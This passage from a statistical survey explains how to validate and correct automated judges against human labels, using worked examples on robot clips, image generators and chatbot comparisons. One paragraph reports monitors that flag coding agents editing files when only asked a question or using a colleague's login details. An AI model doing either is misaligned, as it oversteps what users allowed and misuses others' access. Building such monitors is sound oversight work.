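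Arawjo demonstrates the problem with eight prompts for a small language model that sorts customer-support messages into categories. Arawjo ran all eight on 120 messages with human labels and used the full set to determine which prompt was best. The top scorer on 20 random messages was a worse prompt 43% of the time.

Intervals for the differences between prompts help only if the method suits small samples. Eight prompts form 28 pairs, and even after a correction for that many comparisons, at least one bootstrap interval missed the true difference in about 90% of draws. With a method by Bonett and Price, this happened in only 0.6% of draws. However, with 20 messages, that method ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. With 80 messages, it did so in 97%, though this may be too optimistic because 80 messages is two thirds of the set used to calculate the true differences.

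Bonett and Price's interval is easy to compute for two judges graded on the same items. Let *b* be the number of items that only judge A got right, and *c* the number that only judge B got right. Add 1 to each count and 2 to the number of items:

d = (b − c) / (n + 2)

interval = d ± 1.96 × √([(b + c + 2)/(n + 2) − d²] / (n + 2))

If judge A alone is right on 12 of 100 items and judge B alone on 5, the 95% confidence interval for A's advantage runs from −1 to 15 percentage points, so A's 7-point lead could be luck. The lead depends only on the 17 items that one judge got right and the other got wrong, so reading those items will help explain the difference.

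By contrast, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had enough labels that chance had little effect on their choice of judge. *Order Is Not Layout* studies whether image generators place the first thing a prompt mentions on the left. To choose a judge, the researchers sampled 400 images for each of six measures, 2,400 in total, and had experts label them. They tested four vision-language models against these labels, got kappas of 0.47, 0.62, 0.72 and 0.81, and chose the highest scorer, Qwen3-VL-8B. With this many labels, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the winner's lead of 0.09 is very unlikely to be chance, and picking the best of four inflates its score by about 0.01 at most.

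Even with a large sample, the pooled kappa is hard to interpret because people gave the great majority of images the same label on most of the six measures. If the labels for "left" and "correct" share a code, as they appear to, a program could ignore the images, always give each measure's most common label, and still reach a pooled kappa of about 0.63 on the images that people considered valid. The third-best model did about as well. A separate kappa for each measure would be more informative but would rest on fewer items. For example, when a prompt's word order conflicted with the correct layout, people judged only 9.2% of the valid images correct, or at most 37 images.

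### Choosing a sample size

The number of labels should follow from the decision they have to support.

1. Choose the rate that matters most, such as sensitivity when missed successes are costly, and how precisely it must be known.
2. Find the number of items needed in the class that this rate uses. For an expected rate *p* and a margin *w* on each side, it is about 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*w*².
3. Multiply by the design effect, using the number of items *of that class* in each group. Without an estimate of *ρ*, take one item per group if possible.
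4. Divide by the share of that class in the pool to get the number of random items to label. If this is too many, oversample items that the judge accepted or rejected and reweight the results.
5. Set aside separate items for tuning the prompt and choosing among judges.
6. Label a small pilot sample to check the guesses in steps 2 to 4, then fix the final number. Stopping as soon as the result looks good is another way of selecting for luck.

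| Expected rate | Items of that class for a margin of 0.10 | For a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 81 | 323 |
| 0.80 | 62 | 246 |
| 0.90 | 35 | 139 |

Suppose a robot succeeds on 20% of its attempts, and the pool has ten videos of each scene. A team expects a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and wants to estimate both to within 0.10. Estimating sensitivity this precisely would take 62 successes if the videos were independent. With two successes per scene and *ρ* at 0.3, the design effect is 1.3, which raises the number required to 81. Finding that many takes about 405 random videos from some 40 scenes. Specificity would take 35 failures if the videos were independent, but with eight failures per scene the design effect is 3.1, which raises the number to 109. The 405 videos will contain about 324 failures, which is more than enough.

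Showing that a judge meets a minimum standard, such as 85% agreement with people, takes a different calculation. If the judge agrees with people on 92 of 100 items, the lower end of the interval is 85%. But a judge whose true agreement rate is 92% will score below 92 about half the time, and the lower end will then fall below 85%. To have an 80% chance that the lower end is above 85% for such a judge, the team needs about 175 items.

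Arawjo advises labeling at least 15 items, and preferably 30, for each system or condition. That advice is for correcting a judge's results, which the next section covers. Measuring a judge's sensitivity is a different task and requires far more than 15 labels.

### What ten items can show

Very small audits are worth doing because a few items are usually enough to expose a badly broken judge. A judge that is right half the time has a 0.1% chance of getting all ten randomly chosen items right, and one that is right 70% of the time has a 3% chance. For a judge with 90% accuracy, the chance is about one in three, so a perfect score on ten items isn't enough to tell a good judge from an excellent one.

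Lim and Neo ran audits of this size on three other text-only judges, each of which looked for one kind of misbehaviour by coding agents. For each judge, a person who hadn't seen the verdicts labelled ten transcripts, including some borderline ones. Two of the judges matched the person on every transcript the person could decide, which was ten transcripts for one judge and eight for the other. Lim and Neo state that the check was meant to catch serious faults, not to bound the error rate tightly.

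The third judge agreed with the person on only seven of the ten transcripts. It was supposed to flag agents that edited files when the user had just asked a question. In all three disagreements, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which counted as edits under the rubric but not to the person. Lim and Neo kept the rubric and attributed the disagreements to the person misreading it. By the person's standard, only about 55% of the judge's flags would be right, so the rates they report depend heavily on the definition of an edit. Reading the three transcripts revealed this problem, which a kappa from 400 labels might not have shown.

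Ten items are too few to check reliably for rare misses. One of the two judges with a perfect score looked for agents that used a colleague's login details, and it flagged only 1% to 6% of runs. If it had missed as many cases as it caught, about 3% of the runs it passed would be misses. The audit included three runs that the judge had clearly passed, and three such runs chosen at random would include a miss only about 9% of the time.

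## Correcting the pass rate a judge reports

Suppose a team runs the OSCAR judge on 1,000 new clips of one robot, and the judge passes 380 of them. The robot's true success rate is probably not 38%, because this judge has a sensitivity of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.90. It would pass 10% of the clips from a robot that never succeeded and 66% of the clips from one that always did.

An imperfect judge therefore overstates the pass rates of weak systems and understates those of strong ones. Wu and Gao conclude from their 100 clips that the judge under-reports success, but that holds only for robots that truly succeed more than 23% of the time, the rate at which the judge's false passes and false failures cancel out. That rate is higher for a lenient judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses as its main example a judge with a sensitivity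 of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overstates the pass rate of every system with a true rate below 75%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, simple algebra removes the bias. The earlier formula for the rate a judge reports can be rearranged as

judged rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

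Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the robot above it gives

(0.38 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.66 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.56 = 0.50

The denominator is Youden's J, the factor by which a judge shrinks true differences in pass rate. Dividing by J restores those differences, but it also magnifies any error in the judged rate, by a factor of 1.8 when J is 0.56 and 10 when J is 0.1.

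The formula can also return a rate below 0% or above 100%. If the OSCAR judge passed 8% of a robot's clips, the corrected rate would be −4%. Analysts usually replace such a rate with 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. A result slightly out of range may be sampling noise, but one far out of range suggests that the judge's error rates on the robot's clips differ from those in the validation set.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

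The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the judged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Its approximate variance adds a term for each and divides the sum by J². For the robot with 380 passes in 1,000, the terms are:

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Judged rate, from 1,000 clips | 0.38 × 0.62 / 1,000 = 0.00024 | 13% |
| Specificity, from 50 failures | (1 − 0.50)² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 50 = 0.00045 | 25% |
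| Sensitivity, from 50 successes | 0.50² × 0.66 × 0.34 / 50 = 0.00112 | 62% |

standard error = √0.00181 / 0.56 = 0.076

The 95% interval is 0.50 ± 1.96 × 0.076, or about 35% to 65%. Most of that width comes from having only 50 labelled successes. Running the judge on a million more clips would narrow the interval only slightly, to between 36% and 64%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 35% to 41% and exclude the corrected rate of 50%.

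The simple interval can be too narrow when the labelled set is small, and a class on which the judge made no errors adds no uncertainty to it. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval from epidemiology that adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class of labelled items, adds about two passes and two failures to the judged items, and shifts the centre slightly. For the OSCAR figures, the adjusted interval is 35% to 66%, almost the same as the simple one. In their simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every true rate they tried. The interval that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true rate, except near the crossover.

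They also tried it on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and a tenth of the votes served as the labelled set. The intervals for six chatbots' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of random splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels bring the interval's width under 10 points. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it passes 30% of an unlimited pool. Correcting that pass rate gives a true rate of exactly zero, so the lower half of the interval is negative and gets cut off. This makes the example a poor basis for planning. With the same judge and a system that succeeds half the time, the simple formula gives about 640 labels, 320 of each class. Even for the original example, the published formula seems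 to give roughly 180 labels of each class instead of 200 in total.

### Dividing the labels between the classes

A team that can choose how many successes and failures to label should put more labels where they reduce the variance most. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for accurate judges:

labelled failures / labelled successes = (1 / judged rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

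For the robot with a judged rate of 38%, the ratio is 0.9, so an even split is fine. For a robot that succeeds 10% of the time, the OSCAR judge would report 15.6%, and the ratio would be 2.9, or about 75 failures and 25 successes. With an unlimited number of judged clips, this split narrows the margin from ±13.6 points to ±11.4, because when a robot rarely succeeds, the judge has few successes to miss and the judge's sensitivity hardly affects the reported rate.

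To use the rule, the team needs rough values for the error rates, which Lee and colleagues obtain from a pilot of about ten labels per class. The team must also be able to find items of a given class, which is easy in an archive of labelled clips. If the clips are unlabelled, the team has to guess each clip's class from the judge's verdict and then reweight the results.

### When human labels alone do better

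If a team can afford 100 new labels, it could apply them to a random sample of the robot's clips and ignore the judge. With 50 successes in 100, the interval would be 40% to 60%, narrower than the 35% to 65% from the corrected judge. With an accurate enough judge the correction does win, and Lee and colleagues work out when. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, with unlimited judged items, the corrected rate has the smaller variance in these cases:

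| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which correcting the judge beats human labels alone |
|---|---|
| Below 0.85 | None |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between chatbots' answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction still makes sense when the validation labels already exist and nobody can label the new system's outputs.

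The same calculation matters when a team wants to show that a system meets a standard. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. It converts the limit into the failure rate the judge would report for a system exactly at that limit, then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in the judged rate and in the judge's two error rates.

Suppose a robot can be approved only if its true failure rate is below 25%, the OSCAR judge scores 1,000 clips, and people label 100 random clips. At the 25% limit, the judge would call 48% of clips failures, since it also marks a third of the successful ones as failures. With about 25 failures and 75 successes among the labels, the margin for a 5% risk of wrongly approving the robot is 7.6 points, so the judge's failure rate has to be below 40.4%. That corresponds to a true failure rate of about 11%.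 Without the judge, the robot could be approved with up to 17 failures among the same 100 labels.

If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the corresponding figure would be about 20%. Feng and colleagues call the difference between knowing the error rates and estimating them the "oracle gap", and find it in every practical method they test. Their own test detects good systems less often than some alternatives do, but they accept this because it shows how the judge errs, which helps in choosing a judge.

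### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the human labels only to learn the judge's error rates. If the labelled items are a random sample of the system's outputs, they also carry direct information about its pass rate, which the formula throws away. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled items + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled items

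Suppose the judge passes 36% of 1,000 unlabelled clips. The team also draws 100 random clips of the same robot, of which people pass 50 and the judge passes 38. The human pass rate on these 100 clips is 12 percentage points higher than the judge's, so the corrected estimate is 36% + 12% = 48%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes how the human labels measure the judge's systematic error, while each further judged item reduces the variance without adding bias.

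The method works for ratings as well as verdicts, and it doesn't require knowing why the judge errs. But the average difference comes from only 100 items, and its uncertainty can cancel the benefit of using the judge. With a very large unlabelled pool, the method beats human labels alone only if the human-judge difference varies less than the human label does. In the example, the variance is 0.21 for the difference and 0.25 for the label, so the gain is small. If the robot succeeded 10% of the time and the judge kept its error rates, the variances would be 0.12 and 0.09, and the team would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

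A refinement called PPI++ avoids most such losses by giving the judge a weight:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled items + weight × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled items − judge's pass rate on the labelled items)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 gives an estimate based only on the human labels. The data determine the weight that minimises the variance, here about 0.54. The estimate is 0.50 + 0.54 × (0.36 − 0.38), or 49%. The judge's lower pass rate on the larger pool suggests that the labelled sample contained slightly more successes than usual, and the weighted estimate corrects for part of this excess.

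| Method, with the same 100 labels and 1,000 judged clips | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 36% | 33% to 39% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 46% | 32% to 61% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 48% | 39% to 57% |
| PPI++ | 49% | 41% to 57% |
| Human labels alone | 50% | 40% to 60% |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches more generally. In its simulations, PPI++ performed better than Rogan-Gladen, most clearly when the judge was poor.

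With few labels, the weight is a noisy estimate. Arawjo notes that with 15 to 50 labels PPI++ can do worse than the human labels alone, and proposes a version that resamples the labels to measure how consistently the judge appears useful, adjusts the weight accordingly and widens the interval. A different problem arises if the judge matches people on all 30 labelled items, because the method then estimates the judge's error rate as zero. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items per system to the labelled set, one false pass and one false fail, and disclosing the addition.

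The labelled items have to be a random sample of the outputs under study. If annotators label only the clips that look doubtful, the average difference between the judge's and the annotators' labels applies only to doubtful clips. The sample also has to exclude items used to tune the judge's prompt.

### Reusing labels for another system

Labelling a fresh sample for every new system is expensive, so teams want to validate a judge once and reuse its error rates. Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan-Gladen correction allows this even if the new system has a different success rate, but that prediction-powered inference does not.

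The OSCAR clips, half of which Wu and Gao chose to be successes, show how the corrections differ. If a robot truly succeeds on 20% of its attempts, the judge would report 21.2%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.212 − 0.10) / 0.56 = 20%. Adding the average difference of 0.12 from the OSCAR clips would give 33%, because those clips contain far more successes for the judge to miss. In simulations, Lee and colleagues kept the true rate at 50% while varying the labelled set's success rate from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased.

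All of this assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that the model and prompt stay the same, but the items differ between the sets, and some successes are harder to recognise than others.

In the robot results from Navasardyan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on one source of robot videos and 0.60 on another, which showed assembly tasks where success depends on small parts making contact. Its J was therefore 0.80 on the first and 0.20 on the second. Suppose, for simplicity, that its sensitivity equaled its specificity within each source. For a robot that succeeds on 20% of assembly attempts, the judge would report a pass rate of 44%. Correcting this with the error rates from the first source would give 42%, still more than twice the true rate.

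Comparisons between systems are even less reliable. Suppose two policies both succeed half the time, but the second often leaves its gripper in front of the camera, which lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.66 to 0.45. The judge reports a pass rate of 38% for the first policy and 27.5% for the second. Correcting both with the OSCAR error rates gives 50% and 31%. The false gap grows from 10.5 points to 19 because the correction divides every difference by J, whether or not the difference is real.

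Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such errors in real data. Two text-only judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, whose answer key supplied the true labels. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
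| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Applying a shared correction to both models made the better one appear far worse, with false confidence. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided that false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful because dividing by a J of 0.09 magnifies sampling error. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the better model's lead. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim when the judge is this poor, regardless of which estimator looks best.

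Switching to PPI++ while sharing labels between systems doesn't solve the problem. Fiedler shows that if the labels come from system C and the estimate is for system A, the estimate is unbiased only with a weight of 1/J. The judge's pass rates for the two systems differ by J times the true difference, and the weight must cancel that factor. With a weight of 1/J, PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen formula and has the same weakness.

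Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system before sharing labels, and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing, but one that includes zero is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In the maths results, the difference in J was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.02, and the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. The check also requires labels from every system, so sharing saves little labelling until a team has established that the judge performs similarly on all its systems.

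### Significance tests on raw judge scores

Researchers often report good agreement between a judge and people, then run an ordinary significance test on the judge's scores. If two systems are equally good, a test at the usual 5% level should find a difference 5% of the time. In Arawjo's simulations of judges that slightly favour one system, these false positives were far more common. On rating scales such as 1 to 5, the problem was worst when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, a range that people usually call "almost perfect". This was true for several agreement measures, including a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The false positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

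A judge's errors combine random noise from item to item with a bias towards one system, for example because that system's answers are longer. Noise lowers the judge's agreement with people, but it also makes the test less likely to pick up the bias. A less noisy judge with the same bias therefore agrees better with people and produces more false findings.

For example, let human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and let a judge rate one of two equally good systems 0.2 points too high. With 200 outputs from each system:

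| Standard deviation of the judge's noise | Correlation with people | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 43% |

Judging more outputs makes this worse. With 1,000 from each system, the second judge produces a false finding 98% of the time. The shift of 0.2 barely affects the correlation because it is small compared with the spread of quality among outputs, but the test is designed to detect small shifts in the average.

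On whole-number scales, false positives become less common at the highest correlations because rounding removes small biases. A judge with almost no noise that scores 0.2 points too high still rounds to the right grade. Continuous scores aren't rounded, and their false positive rate kept rising with the correlation. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa did mean fewer false positives, but with strong bias the false positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

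Arawjo's example with real data uses 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained raters scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models also scored the essays, and their average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters on a random sample of 120. The models' scores differed significantly between topics on a standard test (p = 0.0002). The models had rated one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 too low. When Arawjo corrected the test with prediction-powered inference, p was 0.31. Across 300 random choices of which 120 essays supplied the human labels, the corrected test showed a significant difference in 5% of cases.

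Arawjo concludes that researchers should correct every such test, however good the agreement looks. This seems right for a judge that favors some systems over others, even slightly. Agreement calculated on the pooled items can't reveal this bias, but comparing the average human-judge difference across systems can, if each system has enough labels.

### How many labels to collect

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the choice as a problem of study design. The judge grades all *N* items and people grade a random *n* of them, and the estimate combines both. The planner starts from *n\**, the number of human labels that would be enough without a judge, and from ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's. Kim's variance formula can be solved for the number of labels:

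n = N × (1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

If 200 human labels would be enough and ρ² is 0.7, then judging 2,000 items reduces the requirement to 65 labels:

2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7) = 64.5

Having the judge grade only 400 items reduces the number of human labels needed from 200 to 93. However many items the judge grades, that number can't fall below *n\** × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. If ρ² were 0.1, the judge could save at most 20 of the 200 labels.

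For yes-or-no labels, the correlation ρ is the phi coefficient, which is 0.58 for the OSCAR judge. This gives a ρ² of 0.33, so with 2,000 judged clips the team would need 138 human labels instead of 200. But the correlation was measured on 100 clips, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.69. The true requirement could therefore be anywhere from 109 to 166 labels, and planning for the upper end is safer.

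Arawjo uses the same relation in the other direction, to ask how many human labels a mixed design is worth:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

With the OSCAR judge, 100 human labels among 1,100 clips are equivalent to 143 labels. Arawjo recommends using a judge when ρ² is at least 0.4, which increases the effective number of labels by about half if the judged pool is large. For yes-or-no verdicts, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Below a ρ² of 0.2, or a kappa of about 0.43, the gain is too small to justify the effort. The OSCAR judge falls between these two thresholds. Even at a ρ² of 0.4, the saving can be small in absolute terms. For example, 30 labels among 300 items are equivalent to 47 labels. To compare two systems on the same tasks, Arawjo advises labelling both outputs for each sampled task and calculating ρ² on the differences between them.

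If the judge is better on some kinds of item than others, people should label more of the kinds it grades badly. Kim's example has 500 items of each of two kinds, with a ρ² of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other, and a target equivalent to 200 human labels. The design with the fewest labels uses 33 items of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in total. That is about 7% fewer than the roughly 101 needed when both kinds are sampled at the same rate. In Kim's other examples, the reduction reaches 13% when the judge is very good on one kind and nearly useless on the other. Kim compares the 94-label design with one that needs 195, but that one puts most of its labels on the kind the judge already grades well.

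## When a validated judge stops agreeing with people

Image generators and robot policies change quickly, so a validated judge may soon be grading outputs unlike any in its validation set. GenEval, a benchmark for image generators, is the best-documented example. Its automatic grader agreed well with people in 2023, but by 2025 its scores for new generators were far too low.

### GenEval

GenEval has 553 prompts that ask for simple things, such as three objects of one kind or two objects in a stated position. Its grader is a fixed program that uses older vision models and no prompted model. An object detector finds the objects in an image, and the program counts them and compares their positions. If the prompt specifies a colour, CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, picks the most likely colour for each object. An image passes only if it contains everything the prompt asked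 for.

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) compared this grader with people on 1,200 images, each labeled by five annotators. The grader agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, the grader matched them 91% of the time. This was a respectable validation, and over the next two years developers reported GenEval scores for most major image generators.

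Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *GenEval 2* with eight generators released over about three years. They collected 23,226 annotations, three per image. The last column of this table is a calculation explained below.

| Generator | Images people passed | GenEval's score | Score with fixed error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 45% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 55% |
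| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 68% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 69% |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 66% |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 76% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 80% |

GenEval's scores are within about 3 points of human scores for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. An error this large matters because papers in this field often report improvements of 2 or 3 points over earlier generators. GenEval also ranks Gemini third, while people rank it first.

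Kamath and colleagues attribute the gap to a change in the images. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. It recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one generated by Bagel a bench. The position rules also cause errors. In a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, the outlines of the two objects overlap heavily, so the program is likely to mark the image as incorrect.

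However, most of the gap would have appeared even if the grader were as good on new images as on old ones. If its sensitivity and specificity had both stayed at 0.85, close to its agreement with people in 2023, it would still have understated the pass rates of strong systems, as any imperfect judge does. The last column gives the scores it would have reported. All eight are within 5 points of its actual scores, and the expected gap for Gemini is 13 points.

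Fixed error rates can't explain all of the disagreement. People passed nearly the same share of images from Qwen-Image and Gemini, but GenEval scored Gemini 6 points lower, which is probably too large a gap to be chance with 553 images each. Gemini's images seem to be harder for GenEval to grade correctly. Properly separating this effect from that of fixed error rates would require GenEval's sensitivity and specificity for each generator, which the published scores don't provide.

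The overall agreement rate would have been a poor warning. If nearly all the grader's errors on Gemini's images came from failing images that people passed, it could still have agreed with people on 82% of the images, almost the same as in 2023. But it failed 24.6% of the images and people failed only 6.9%, so at least 72% of its "incorrect" verdicts were wrong. GenEval's scores also obscured how close generators were to the benchmark's maximum. With longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people passed 96.7% of Gemini's images, while GenEval's score was only 82.1%.

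### Grading small parts

Kamath and colleagues built a harder benchmark, GenEval 2, and a judge for it called Soft-TIFA. VQAScore uses the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" to one question about the whole prompt. Soft-TIFA uses a separate question for each object, attribute, count and relation, and records the probability that the model gives to each correct answer. It combines these probabilities with a geometric mean, which drops sharply when one value is low. If four parts score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.78 and the geometric mean is 0.61.

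With Qwen3-VL-8B answering the questions, Soft-TIFA had an AUROC of 0.945 against human labels, compared with 0.924 for VQAScore. Most of the advantage came from images made with rewritten prompts, where Soft-TIFA scored 0.944 and VQAScore 0.905. With the original prompts, the scores were 0.942 and 0.935.

Kamath and colleagues argue that Soft-TIFA also drifts less. They ran Soft-TIFA and VQAScore with three releases of the Qwen model, from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With VQAScore, AUROC was high for image generators older than the judge and fell for newer ones, and with Soft-TIFA it fell less. They suggest that a question about one object may be easier to answer in an unfamiliar style of image than a question about the whole scene, but they don't test this. They warn that Soft-TIFA may drift too over a longer period. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so its fall is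 better evidence of real drift than the widening gap in GenEval's scores. It isn't conclusive, because a better generator's remaining mistakes may be subtler. The newest Qwen model, which Kamath and colleagues recommend, came out after nearly all the generators in the test, so its drift is unknown.

Soft-TIFA's score is the geometric mean of the scores for an image's parts, not a pass rate. If five parts each score 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.9, but the chance that all five are right is 0.59 if the errors are independent. On GenEval 2, people passed 31.0% of Gemini's images, while Gemini's Soft-TIFA score was 44.6%. For Qwen-Image, the figures were 26.8% and 33.8%. Soft-TIFA ranks the two generators in the same order as people do, but the difference between them is 10.8 points instead of 4.2.

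A judge can also stop agreeing with people when developers improve their systems against similar criteria. EPIC (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) breaks a prompt into separate requirements, checks each image against them, and edits or regenerates the image until it passes or the budget runs out. This raised a generator's Soft-TIFA score on GenEval 2 from 34% to 71%, and the average VQAScore on another set of prompts, DrawBench, from 0.856 to 0.896. But when people compared DrawBench images without knowing which method had made them, they showed no significant preference for EPIC over any of four alternatives, including the plain generator. With 200 pairs per comparison, the study could have missed a modest preference. The gain on GenEval 2 may also be real, since the human comparison didn't include that benchmark. Still, the DrawBench result is a good reason to collect new human labels before trusting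 a large gain from this kind of search.

### One judge on fourteen sources

A judge can also fail on outputs from the same year if they come from a different source. Navasardyan and colleagues designed the robot benchmark FailBench to measure this. Its 2,197 attempts come from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and 2 simulated. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, whereas researchers often stage failures or create them by editing recordings.

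Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 13 judges, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.77 over 13 sources (the fourteenth contains only failures). These are some of the results:

| Source | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC (staged failures) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| PhAIL (moving items between bins) | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| BridgeData V2 (edited recordings) | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
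| SimplerEnv (simulation) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| RH20T (human-operated arms) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| REASSEMBLE (assembly) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Average of 13 sources | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Each of five judges scores highest on at least one source, so a team that chose its judge using a single source could easily choose the wrong one. For example, Guardian, a model trained to detect robot failures, scores 0.85 on the BridgeData failures and 0.74 on another set, both created by its developers. On the other 11 sources it averages 0.60, below the 0.64 of the general-purpose model it was trained from.

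Gemini's balanced accuracy differs between two sources by 12 points on average and by as much as 30. Sampling error explains only about an eighth of the variance between sources, so an interval calculated from one source is a poor guide to accuracy on another. With 400 labels from a single source, a balanced accuracy of 0.80 has an interval of about ±0.04. If sources vary as they do here, the uncertainty about a typical other source is closer to ±0.19. Splitting the 400 labels evenly across eight sources would reduce that uncertainty to about ±0.08. These figures are rough because Navasardyan and colleagues picked the sources to be different from each other.

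The type of robot doesn't seem to explain the differences. Navasardyan and colleagues read a sample of the errors, mostly Gemma's, and found that judges usually detect when the robot moves the wrong object but often miss a grasp that slips or a gripper that closes on nothing. No judge exceeds 0.60 on assembly, where success depends on contact.

The errors also illustrate Gemma's lean towards "success" when the evidence is unclear. In one attempt, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and labelled the attempt a success. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. These examples come from an informal inspection of one model's reasoning. Not every model leans this way. RoboFAC-7B, another specialised model,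 answered "failure" for all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes in one source. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but on a test set where 79.7% of the attempts were failures.

### Errors that reorder systems

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, report data in which a judge's errors change the ranking of systems. They studied models that answer a question as if they could see the relevant image when the one they were given is blank or shows something else. They retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to match images with questions and to decline, trying the two kinds of training in both orders.

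Their main judge, GPT-5.5, read a caption of the image that the model had really received. A second judge read only the response. To check them, two people labelled 420 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts or which version had written each one, and a third person settled disagreements. After reweighting, the rates of unsupported answers were:

| Version | People | Judge with caption | Judge with response only |
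|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.4% | 44.8% | 74.1% |
| Matching only | 34.8% | 69.7% | 81.3% |
| Declining, then matching | 22.4% | 51.4% | 58.6% |
| Declining only | 14.8% | 15.5% | 16.7% |
| Matching, then declining | 11.8% | 13.9% | 14.5% |

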